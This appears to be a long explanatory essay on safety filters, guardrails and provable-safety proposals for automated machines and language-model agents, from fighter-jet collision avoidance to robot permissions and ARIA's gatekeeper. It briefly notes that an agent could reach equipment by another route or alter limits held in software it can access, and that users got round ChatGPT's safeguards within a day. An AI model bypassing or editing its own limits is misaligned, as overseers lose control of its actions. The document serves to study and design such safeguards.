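In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warning to pull up sounded in the cockpit, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for him to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the F-16 level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Neither the warning nor the instructor could have saved him, because both relied on the student to act.

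Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's fighters, reports that the test programme included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the calculation used earlier for the distillation column, the failure rate in the conditions tested was below about 1 in 550, at 95% confidence. More than 600 F-16s had the system by 2016, and the May incident was its fourth recorded save. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, later counted 10 pilots and nine aircraft saved, according to Defence Blog. The F-35 has had the system since 2019.

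Four saves in about the first 20 months is roughly 2.4 a year, close to the earlier average of 2.6 crashes a year. One would expect this if the system were preventing most of these crashes, although the numbers are small and the fleet had changed. Counts of saves also leave out any crash that happened with the system switched off or outside the conditions in which it works.

### Learned agents in the X-62A

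The X-62A is an F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School modified so experimental software can fly it. Machine-learning agents first flew it in December 2022 under a programme of DARPA, the American military's research agency. In September 2023 they fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

The agents had control only within enforced limits, such as a limit on the load on the aircraft's structure. If the aircraft exceeded a limit, its safety system disconnected the experimental software and returned control to the safety pilots on board. The pilots could also disconnect the software themselves, but the Air Force said they never needed to during the dogfights.

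DARPA reported 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software in less than a year. Proving each new version of the agents safe would have been very slow, and perhaps impossible. Keeping the limits separate from the controller meant that they and the pilots' switch could stay the same as the agents changed.

The flights are much weaker evidence about how safe the agents were. Even 21 flights without an intervention would be consistent with a true rate of one intervention in every eight flights. DARPA said in early 2023 that the agents had behaved somewhat differently in the air than in simulation, though without major problems. A filter designed on the same simulator could contain the same errors.

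### When the floor is slippery

Return to the robot that is 2 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. Someone has spilled oil, and the robot can now brake at only 1 m/s². It needs

0.4 + 4 ÷ 2 = 2.4 m

to stop, so it has already left the true safe set. The filter's model still has the old braking figure and calculates 1.4 m. It approves the command to continue at 2 m and again at 1.6 m. At 1.2 m it orders the robot to brake, and the robot hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s. The filter approved or chose every command, and its calculations were correct for a dry floor.

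The proof behind a filter depends on several assumptions, and any of them can fail:

| Assumption | How it can fail | What happens to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The model is correct | The floor is slippery | It needs 2.4 m, not 1.4 m |
| The readings are fresh | The distance reading is 0.3 seconds old | It is 0.6 m closer than the filter calculates |
| The actuators are strong enough | A heavy load doubles its mass, so the same force brakes it half as hard | It needs 2.4 m, not 1.4 m |
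| The problem has a solution | A person steps out 0.8 m ahead | No command can stop it in time |

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. Barrier functions tolerate small errors somewhat better. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), noise and modelling errors can push a machine out of the safe set, but the barrier condition then tends to bring it back. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed machine stays within a slightly larger set. Designers can allow for this by placing the edge of the safe set a little before the real danger. This margin helps when a reading is wrong by a few centimetres, but not when oil adds a metre to the robot's stopping distance.

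The designer could include oil in W by always assuming braking of 1 m/s². At 2 m from the wall, the filter would then limit the robot to about 1.8 m/s instead of 2.5. That reduction seems reasonable here, but if the floor might be icy, the robot would have to move very slowly all year. The robot could measure its braking and update the model, but it would detect a slippery floor only by braking on it.

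Stale readings are a particular problem for robots with large neural networks, because the world keeps changing while the network computes. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a target can be out of date before the robot acts on it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, describe a robot that loses track of an obstacle when something hides it. The robot's model predicts a clear path, and by the time the obstacle reappears, the robot can't stop. If the filter relies on the same model, it approves the path too. Insulin pumps and airliners have failed in a similar way. A separate distance sensor for the filter would help, unless the same object blocks its view.

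### When no command is safe

A filter still has to send a command when none meets its conditions. Suppose a person steps out 0.8 m ahead of the robot, too close for it to avoid a collision. If the filter repeats the last command, the robot hits them at 2 m/s. If it brakes fully at once, the robot hits them at about 0.9 m/s, which is much less dangerous.

Many designs therefore allow a violation and make it as small as they can. Schoellig and colleagues describe the standard method, which replaces a limit g(s, a) ≤ 0 with

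g(s, a) ≤ ε, where ε ≥ 0,

and adds a penalty λ₁ε + λ₂ε² to the quantity that the filter minimises. In well-behaved problems, if λ₁ is large enough, the filter breaks the limit only when no command can keep it. If λ₁ is too small, the filter may accept a violation that it could have avoided, much as the reward for the distillation column let the liquid level drift to save steam. Wabersich and Zeilinger use a similar method to guide a machine back towards its safe set after an error has pushed it out.

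Another option is to fix the order of responses in advance. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), the robot first brakes to a stop, then backs up to the last position that had a safe action, then looks for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take over. The paper recommends reporting how often the robot uses each response, because a robot that avoids collisions by constantly stopping isn't much use.

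### Training behind a filter

If engineers add a filter only after training, the controller may depend on commands that the filter blocks. This may have happened to the insulin program that had every dose changed by the safety layer. Walter and colleagues included the filter in training, so the program learned from the commands the machine actually received. In three simulated control tasks, their programs did at least as well as programs trained without a filter. Most of the programs in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* also learned better with a shield.

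During this training, the filter may move many unsafe proposals to the same point on the edge of the safe set, and the program then can't tell which proposal was closer to being right. Walter and colleagues changed how their filters pass this information back to the program. They also assume that a safe command always exists, and a safe set that guarantees this can be hard to calculate for complex machines.

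These results show that a filter need not reduce performance, but not that it works on a real machine. The simulator and the filter can use the same model of how the machine moves, and the simulation includes conditions such as a slippery floor only if someone thought to add them.

### Learned filters

For many machines nobody has a good model, but there are plenty of records. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, train a neural network to predict how sensitive a measurement is to each command. If the measurement is now c and the commands are a, the next value is approximately

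c + g · a,

where g is the list of sensitivities in the current state. If this exceeds the limit u, the filter changes the commands as little as possible:

a* = a − λg, where λ = (c + g · a − u) ÷ (g · g).

For example, suppose a room is at 24 °C, the limit is 25 °C, and a program proposes slowing both a fan and a pump by 1 unit. The network estimates that slowing the fan will add 1 °C and slowing the pump will add 2 °C, bringing the room to 27 °C. Then λ = 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, and the filter slows the fan by 0.6 units and the pump by 0.2, which gives exactly 25 °C. The filter changes the pump's command more because the pump has a larger effect on the temperature.

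The correction takes a few arithmetic operations and doesn't require an expert to write down the physics. Dalal and colleagues report no violations while a reinforcement learning program trained behind this filter in simulation. They left some slack in the limits, because one step isn't always enough to stop a moving object, and assumed that only one limit matters at a time. Their count excludes violations caused by the random actions they used to collect data for the filter. Breaking a limit during that stage ended the attempt, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a chemical plant.

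The main objection to a learned filter is that it no longer comes with a proof of safety. Like BCOOLER's prediction networks, it can approve a harmful command if it underestimates the command's effect, and nobody can predict when this will happen.

Some methods recover part of the guarantee by estimating how wrong the learned model could be and treating that error as a disturbance. The filter then has to keep the machine safe for every model within the error range. Schoellig and colleagues explain that some of these methods give probabilities and others give worst-case bounds, but all need assumptions about the machine. For instance, the estimated error can be too small if the model assumes the wrong type of formula. An error range estimated from records of a dry floor is also unlikely to cover the machine's behavior on an oily one.

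Zhong and colleagues use a learned network to predict how risky and how useful each candidate action is and to rank the candidates. A separate filter with fixed rules removes any action that would break the robot's limits. The guarantee that the robot stays within those limits therefore doesn't depend on the network's predictions, though a bad prediction can make the robot clumsy or slow. The guarantee does depend on the filter's model of the robot and on its sensors, and Zhong and colleagues exclude unexpected loads and blind spots from it.

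In 600 simulated attempts at household tasks, the combination succeeded 7 percentage points more often than the fixed filter alone. It also succeeded 3 points more often than ranking alone, but that difference could be due to chance. The share of collisions the system failed to predict fell from 21% to 14%. Zhong and colleagues say they compared the systems at equal recall, which is puzzling, because recall normally means the share of collisions a system predicts, and that share differed. The network would still miss about one collision in seven, so it is useful for choosing between actions but far too unreliable to decide alone which ones are safe.

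## Language-model agents given industrial and robot controls

In a 2026 experiment at the Swedish research institute RISE, AI agents monitored timber drying in a kiln at a simulated sawmill, diagnosed faults and could request actions within preset limits. The readings from a moisture sensor gradually became wrong. According to Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, none of the models RISE tested identified the fault. The false readings led to timber damage, and no alarm went off.

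These agents are language models, the type of program behind chatbots, connected to tools that let them read sensors or operate equipment. Joakim Eriksson of RISE, who built the simulator, says that how well such an agent can perform is limited by what its tools let it see, and that how dangerous it is depends on what they let it do.

Elektroniktidningen doesn't name the models or give the number of runs. At 95% confidence, the true detection rate could be as high as 45% if there were five runs, but would be below 3% if there were a hundred. The magazine also doesn't compare the agents with a human operator or ordinary fault-detection software. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this failure can happen, but it gives little indication of how often it would.

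It also matters whether the agents had enough information to find the fault. Suppose a kiln holds timber that would weigh 20 tonnes fully dry, and the target is 12% moisture, or 2.4 tonnes of water. The moisture sensor reads 12%, but the wood is at 8% and has started to crack. A scale under the stack would show 21.6 tonnes instead of the expected 22.4, so an agent with access to the scale could work out that the sensor was wrong. An agent with only the moisture sensor would see a normal drying curve, and even a better model couldn't detect the fault from that.

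RISE is developing descriptions that specify for software what each sensor measures, where it sits, which unit it uses and which values are reasonable. A temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a timber kiln but may mean a serious fault in a cooling system. The work is part of a project called OTTO. *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*, from the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova, lists the project as running from April 2026 to April 2029 with 11.8 million kronor from the agency. Better descriptions should prevent mix-ups between units or machines. They would help less with slow sensor drift, because a wrong reading of 12% can still be within the reasonable range.

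A tighter limit on the agents' requests might have reduced the damage, but it couldn't have made them raise the alarm, because a hard limit only restricts what an agent does.

### From numbers to tool calls

BCOOLER, the program that ran Trane's chillers, output 12 numbers every five minutes, whereas a language model outputs text. The software around the model treats some of that text as tool calls. A tool call, such as a request to set the kiln to 60 °C, names a tool and supplies the details.

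Robots now work this way too. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) describe a Google model that plans a robot's tasks but leaves the movement to other software. Developers give the model the robot's controls as tools. One tool might steer the robot to a place, and another might be a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. In a demonstration, the planning model used the controls of Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to fetch a snack. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) says such tasks can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

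These commands are much harder to limit than a flow rate. If a pump's maximum is 10 litres a minute and a program sends a command for 12, a limiter can change it to 10. The command "pour the jug into the bottle" has no obvious nearest safe version. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the head of a company called STATE16, notes that mathematical safety filters work only if the action, the state and the constraints are in a form the filter can evaluate. A filter can still check the arm's speed while it pours, but this check doesn't cover what is in the jug.

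### Why permissions belong at the tool

A developer can write a limit into the prompt, the instructions given to the model before it starts. Such limits are easy to write and can cover almost anything, including "be careful around children". But Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) point out in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that a prompt can't guarantee compliance, and that a small change of wording may change what the model does.

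Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, measured how well models follow such instructions. In one example, the prompt limited the robot to 10 kg per arm, required both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kg, and ruled out lifting anything heavier. The model had to point to suitable objects in a picture. Across 164 pairs of pictures and constraints, the models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

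The models date from September 2025, and newer ones may do better. Some of the errors were probably misjudgements of an object's weight or shape, since the models had only a picture to go by. The cause makes little difference when a robot is about to lift something. A cap on the force of the lifting motors would hold whether the model misjudged the object or misunderstood the instruction, because the cap doesn't depend on the model's understanding.

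For a kiln, enforcement at the tool could work like this:

1. The model requests a temperature of 75 °C.
2. A separate program checks that this agent may use the temperature tool at all.
3. The program compares the request with a permitted range, say 40 to 70 °C, and with a rate limit of 2 °C an hour.
4. It checks any conditions on the state of the kiln, such as a closed door.
5. It carries out the request, refuses it, or passes it to a person.

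The program rejects the command at step 3, whatever the model's reasons for requesting 75 °C. It should include the reason in its reply, because the model uses the reply to plan its next step. Two other possible responses are to modify the command or switch to a fallback. The arrangement works only if the agent has no other route to the equipment, such as a password for the kiln's own controller. An agent may also be able to alter limits held in software it can access.

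Constrained decoding, which acts between the prompt and the tool, prevents the model from writing any text that doesn't fit a fixed pattern. A developer could use it to make it impossible for the model to write a temperature above 70 °C. Ramnauth and colleagues explain that this guarantees the form of the output but little about its meaning. For example, a request for 65 °C fits the pattern even when that temperature will crack the wood.

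Ramnauth and colleagues describe a general trade-off between breadth and strength. Prompts and training influence nearly everything a model does, but only make bad behaviour less likely. A check at the tool is far more dependable, but covers only what somebody has written as a rule. Developers have good reason to use both, since they suit different dangers. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* adds that the control model matters more as an agent gains access to more systems. An agent that can change the kiln, the saw schedule and the maintenance log can cause problems that no single tool's limits were designed to handle.

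### Safe motions with harmful results

Suppose a household robot is allowed to move its arm at up to 0.25 metres a second and push with up to 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag. A bottle of bleach is leaking, and someone asks the robot to deal with it. The robot pours the bleach into an empty lemonade bottle, screws on the cap and puts the bottle in the fridge.

Limits on speed or force do not prevent this, because the motion is the same as pouring water and the robot touches nobody. The harm comes the next day, when someone takes a drink. To prevent it, the software has to recognise the liquid and the bottle and predict what a person will do with them.

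Robotics researchers call this problem semantic safety. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for failures that make an otherwise plausible action unsafe. The instruction may be dangerous, or the robot may misunderstand the goal, overlook a constraint, or assume an object can be used in a way it can't. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* treats semantic safety as a separate layer from physical and operational safety, and compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier.

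A safe command can also become dangerous because the robot's information is wrong. This is what Or calls a silent failure, since the software keeps running and nothing reports an error. In his example, a robot is told to move to a pallet in a warehouse, but its map is out of date and an obstacle stands in the aisle. The instruction passes a check because fetching a pallet isn't malicious, and the motor controller accepts the speed because the map shows free space. At 1.2 metres a second, the robot needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a margin, but it can rely on only 0.8 metres.

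Or's remedy is to check before each action whether the evidence is good enough to act on. A cautious version permits an action only if it would be safe in every state that fits the evidence. In the kiln, if the moisture sensor could be wrong by 4 percentage points either way, a reading of 12% would mean that the wood's moisture content was between 8% and 16%. The tool would refuse further drying until someone weighed the stack.

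This check could have saved the timber at RISE if the designers had allowed for an error as large as the one that occurred. It would also interrupt the drying of many batches whose sensors were accurate. A simpler option is an interlock that stops the drying unless someone has weighed the timber in the past 12 hours. Weighing would reveal drift of any size, though up to 12 hours late.

### Harmless steps that combine

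A safety check that evaluates each command separately can miss harm caused by a combination of commands. For example, if a robot mops a kitchen floor and a minute later tells an elderly resident that lunch is ready, she may slip on the wet tiles. The check would approve both commands because each is harmless on its own.

Kim and colleagues argue that robots doing long tasks can seem competent at every step while risk builds up unnoticed. For example, a robot that picks the wrong container in the first minute may do no harm until it uses the contents ten minutes later. By then, each new step may follow reasonably from the one before.

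*From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, gives an example from online shopping. An agent had a cart with seven items costing $469.89, a budget of $50, and time to remove at most five items before checkout. Every removal brings the total closer to the budget, so a rule that judged single steps would approve any of them. One language model used its five removals on three cheap items and the items costing $68.50 and $209.99, which left a bill of $118.98. To get under $50, it had to remove the items costing $209.99, $101.99 and $68.50, leaving only two removals for cheap items. Removing a third cheap item therefore made failure certain, although it lowered the total.

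Designers can write rules about combinations of actions. For example, a robot's software could keep a log and block any call to lunch for 20 minutes after mopping. But someone has to think of the dangerous combinations first, and a robot with 20 permitted actions can fill a ten-step task in about 10 trillion ways (20¹⁰).

Combinations across machines are harder still. Elektroniktidningen notes that slowing or stopping one machine can affect other parts of the production process, so predicting a breakdown is much less risky for an agent than responding to one. Stopping a saw because its bearing is hot may protect the saw but cause problems at the conveyor that is still delivering logs to it. A stop command may therefore need conditions, even though designers often treat it as safe.

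### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

After the accident with the lemonade bottle, a developer might forbid the robot to put bleach in drinks bottles. That rule doesn't cover weedkiller or antifreeze, or bleach in jam jars. A longer list would still have gaps, because a language model can produce requests that nobody on the design team imagined.

The developer could instead write a broader rule that bans hazardous substances from any container people associate with food. This covers weedkiller in a jam jar, but a program can't apply it by comparing text with a list. Usually another learned model has to judge whether the substance is hazardous and whether people associate the container with food. Ramnauth and colleagues warn that such models are error-prone and learn from a finite set of labelled examples. The model can therefore miss cases that its training examples don't cover, just as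 the list misses cases it doesn't include.

One safeguard is to list what the robot may do and refuse everything else. If it may carry any of 30 named objects to any of 10 places, there are 300 possible commands. A careful person could review them in an afternoon and strike out dangerous ones, such as "bleach to the kitchen table". Because the list has no command for pouring, it would, unlike a list of forbidden actions, stop the robot from putting bleach in a lemonade bottle even if nobody had thought of that danger.

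The short list worked because the robot could do very little. It can't water a plant or make tea, for example. If the owner adds pouring from any of 15 containers into any of 20 others, the list doubles to 600 commands, which is still manageable. But those commands form 360,000 ordered pairs, and nobody will review them all.

Lists of permitted actions also depend on correct labels. "Pour from the water jug into the bottle" is a sensible entry, but if the jug contains bleach and the robot mistakes it for water, the list won't prevent the accident. Hospital infusion pumps have the same weakness when the bag holds the wrong drug.

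A robot that needs an action outside its list has to stop or ask someone, and this is more likely to happen during a long task. Suppose a task takes 200 decisions, and each has a 1% chance of needing an action that isn't on the list. If those chances are independent, the robot finishes only 13% of its tasks without help (0.99²⁰⁰). For it to finish 90% of them alone, the chance per decision would have to fall to about 1 in 1,900. Developers will therefore feel constant pressure to lengthen the list.

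The RISE experiment also tests the reply, because the agents there could only request actions within preset limits, and the timber was still damaged. An even shorter list of permitted actions would let an agent only read the sensors and call a person. Such an agent can't harm the timber directly, and this is a sensible place to start for expensive equipment. But it has to recognise that something is wrong before it can call anyone, and none of the models at RISE recognised the problem.

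A list of permitted commands is still the better default for machines that do a few things repeatedly. A kiln, for example, needs perhaps a dozen commands. A household robot is valuable because it can handle requests nobody planned for, so its list would either leave out much of the useful work or grow too long for people to check.

### Guardrails trained on consequences

A guardrail is software that checks a language model's output and intervenes if the output seems unsafe. Most guardrails learn from proxies, such as labelled examples of dangerous text, and respond by blocking the output. Pandya and colleagues argue that a proxy can miss what happens after the output, and that blocking may itself be dangerous, as when a language model is driving a car towards an obstacle and the car will crash unless it is steered away.

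They trained a guardrail called ReGuard on simulated consequences instead. It is a small language model that learned by reinforcement learning in a driving simulator. The car moved at a constant speed, and the guardrail received only a written description of its position and the obstacles around it. The simulator measured ℓ, the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, which falls below zero in a crash. ReGuard learned to estimate

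V = max (min ℓ),

where the minimum is over all future moments and the maximum is over all ways of steering. V is the closest the car will come to a crash if it steers as well as possible from now on.

If steering left would pass an obstacle with 2 metres to spare, steering right would leave half a metre, and going straight would hit it, then V is 2 metres and the car is still safe. If V is below zero, the car has already left its safe set. ReGuard, a learned safety filter, therefore has to step in while V is still positive, and it uses the same calculation to choose which way to steer.

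When each guardrail did all the steering itself, the results were:

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on another language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| Trained on verdicts from a guardrail with exact positions | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| Guardrail with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |

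The first two rows support training on consequences. In the fourth row, however, a guardrail trained on judgments of single actions did slightly better than ReGuard. Those judgments came from a program that had access to the exact position of everything and had already learned the long-term consequences. Such proxies can work well when the judgments are that good, but a program that can produce them rarely exists outside a simulator.

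Pandya and colleagues also used the guardrails to supervise three other language models, stepping in only when a monitor predicted danger. One monitor, trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, often warned too late for the car to recover, so adding a skilled steering program made little difference. Stopping the simulation at each warning produced the fewest crashes, but only because this removed the car from the road, which is impossible with a real car. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

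A failure rate of 18.8% is still far from a hard limit. ReGuard also overestimated its ability to recover, flagging only 56% of the actions after which its steering would fail.

ReGuard did worse when it could only give advice. In another test, it gave spoken-style warnings to a language model playing a human driver. Crashes and other failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% of runs. With a simulated driver who listened only to urgent warnings, they fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. In both cases, Pandya and colleagues had given ReGuard the correct steering direction, so it only had to persuade the driver.

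All of these tests took place in simulation, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a simulator that reports harm reliably. That requirement is reasonable for a car and a few obstacles. To learn that storing bleach in a lemonade bottle is dangerous, the guardrail would need a simulated household in which someone later drinks from the bottle. Designers who think to simulate this could also write a rule against storing bleach that way, although training might generalize to similar cases they didn't think of.

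### Tests of physical common sense

Jindal and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, built a benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0 to measure how well language models recognise physical danger. They started with reports from American emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old had put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. AI models turned the reports into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos, and people supplied the correct answers.

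The best models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the most likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse when an action was involved, with top scores of 74% for judging whether the action was safe and 66% for how severe the remaining risk would be. Models also recognised danger less reliably in videos than in text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. A robot depends on these weaker skills because it has to interpret a camera feed and choose an action.

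It also has to act in time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a toddler to get a pill into their mouth. The smaller, faster models that might run on a robot generally scored lower than the large ones. More computation before answering improved the results but delayed the answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the scenarios and was one of the models tested, which may have favoured it. The scores are also from 2025. A model given extra training on physical constraints beat all the others, so training can at least partly correct the weaknesses.

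Google's newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests the model as a supervisor of tools. Parada says it measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. These tasks are closer to what an agent with real controls has to do. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient because it doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

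Simulated tests have other limits. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that one action can immediately change the risks in a room, which multiple-choice questions don't capture. It adds that resetting a simulation doesn't show that a robot can recover in the physical world. For example, a reset can restore a broken glass without the robot having to deal with the pieces on the floor.

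Even a very high benchmark score would not give the same kind of assurance as a hard limit. A model that judges 99% of actions correctly would make two wrong judgements, on average, in a task with 200 decisions. Most wrong judgements would do no harm, but a factory owner couldn't use the benchmark to predict which ones would be harmful.

### What Google reports about its own robots

Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. When someone approached a humanoid robot, the model stopped it, and work resumed only once the area was clear.

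They also report that the model can find the moment in a video when an event happens, such as a cup becoming full, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a robot pours coffee at 50 millilitres a second, stopping that late would spill about 48 millilitres. The spill would be a nuisance, but it could also injure someone whose hand was under the spout.

The stop for nearby people has a different weakness if the model that plans the task also watches for people. If the model mistakes a crouching child for a pile of laundry, it may send the robot towards the child and also fail to call the stop. This would be a common-cause failure, like an alarm that reads the same stuck gauge as the controller. A laser scanner wired to cut the motors' power would detect an obstacle without identifying it. Parada says Google combines AI safeguards with traditional physical safety measures, which is the right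 approach if the physical measures don't depend on the model.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the model's intended uses, tells users not to rely on the robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare, transport, and any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read strictly, this excludes much of what people want robots for, since a humanoid that falls over in a kitchen can injure someone or break the furniture.

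## Proposals to prove that an AI system's actions are safe

A robot's safety filter can come with a proof that the robot will always be able to stop in time if the floor, the brakes and the sensors match the designers' assumptions. Some researchers want to apply the same idea to far more powerful AI. Each action, or the program that chooses the actions, would come with a mathematical proof of safety. A simple, trusted program would check the proof, so nobody would need to approve the actions one by one.

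*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the strongest claim, that proof is the only way to be certain of controlling AI more capable than people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of methods and recommends them alongside testing and other research.

Both papers start from the limits of testing, which can find faults but can't rule them out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They add that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory cut the failure rate to under 0.4% a decade. The bridge example is a better argument for theory than for proof, because engineers still design bridges with estimates and safety margins.

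### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. In the tank example, the model is the equation for the water level, the specification is that the level stays below the rim, and the verifier is whatever proves that it does.

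The guarantee can be a probability. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, writes the goal roughly as

P(unsafe outcome, starting from C) ≤ p, for every C in I,

where I is the set of starting conditions that the designers consider plausible. The designers can give probabilities for events they understand well, such as a pump failing. For anything else, the proof has to cover every possibility in the set, including the worst.

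Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No numerical guarantee |
| 1 | Learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | Standard tests |
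| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logical rules with some learned concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the proof holds in every possible world | Rules that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the AI's internal workings |
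| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Tests that would cover every input if they ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Tests with a known bound on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Proven limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. One system can also mix levels, for example by using a strict model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

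The top level for world models is easier to reach than it looks if the claim to be proved is modest. For example, proving that a pump's flow will stay under a cap doesn't require a model of the tank, but it also doesn't guarantee that the tank won't overflow.

### A DNA synthesiser, from model to proof

Both papers use the example of a DNA synthesiser, a machine that builds DNA molecules from a sequence a customer sends. Laboratories need these machines for medical research, but someone could also use one to help make a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues propose two guarantees for it, one much more ambitious than the other:

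| | Never make a listed sequence | Keep the risk of harm below a set bound |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How the machine's commands determine the molecule | How molecules affect the human body |
| Specification | The product contains no sequence on the list | The risk of harmful applications stays below the bound |
| Verifier | Proof that the control program refuses every matching order | Proof that every sequence it accepts meets the bound |
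| Main assumptions | The list is complete, and the machine makes what the program commands | The model of disease is right, and so are its data |

The first guarantee is realistic. Its specification is that, for every order x and every listed sequence p, the machine makes nothing if x contains p. DNA has four bases, so even an order of 100 bases could be any of 4¹⁰⁰ sequences, about 10⁶⁰. No one could test them all, but a proof about the program's search routine covers every one.

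The proof remains valid even if a dangerous sequence is missing from the list. It covers only one machine, so it can't rule out harm from combining the products of several machines. The guarantee is a constraint on actions, with unusually strong evidence that the software enforces it.

The second guarantee is an outcome constraint. The proponents want it because it could stop a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed, but the proof depends on a model of human disease.

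### Hardware that demands a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to write software that carries a proof of its own safety. People would write the specification, with help from AI, and secure hardware would run only programs with a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would fit these checks to DNA synthesisers, drones and the chips that run AI.

The scheme doesn't require anyone to trust the AI that writes the proof, because a correct checker rejects a false proof even if a hostile AI submits it. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking each step is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker only 300 lines long that can handle proofs from all of mainstream mathematics.

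They expect the programs that finally run to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify easily. An AI would first learn how to do a task, and then it or another AI would turn that knowledge into code. Dalrymple and colleagues would instead allow the AI to stay opaque, as long as the verifier can check what it does.

Tegmark and Omohundro base their "only path" argument on the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any claim true in every situation consistent with a set of assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable enough AI may find.

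This doesn't follow for a physical system. If the assumptions leave out a tank's drain, nobody can prove from them that the tank won't overflow. Gödel's completeness theorem then implies that some possible tank consistent with those assumptions overflows, but the real tank may have a working drain. The missing proof shows only that the assumptions are too weak.

The argument works better for a computer considered on its own, because a computer has a finite number of states and either can or can't reach a forbidden one. But a proof may be too long to find. A memory of 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If someone finds a clever proof, it can handle huge groups of states at once.

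### ARIA's gatekeeper

The largest test of these ideas was to be a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which committed £59 million to it, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). Dalrymple's original plan was for a "gatekeeper" that would work like this:

1. Experts and AI together write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, and a safety specification. People review every change.
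2. Reinforcement learning trains a controller that performs well and is easy to verify.
3. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in all the conditions the model allows.
4. A small checker, itself formally verified, checks the proof.
5. If the proof is valid, the operator puts the controller to work.

Under this plan, people would approve the model and the specification instead of each command. An error they missed in either would affect every command the controller sent.

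Dalrymple gives an example of a specification:

P(someone suffers harm under the AI who would not have if it had done nothing) < 1 in 10,000.

The condition considers only whether *anyone* suffers harm, so one injury and a million deaths count the same. The comparison with doing nothing also works badly for some machines. If an insulin pump does nothing, its user becomes seriously ill, so a pump that harmed the same user by giving too little insulin would still meet the condition. The designers could compare the pump with its preset rate instead, but the proof doesn't determine which comparison they should use.

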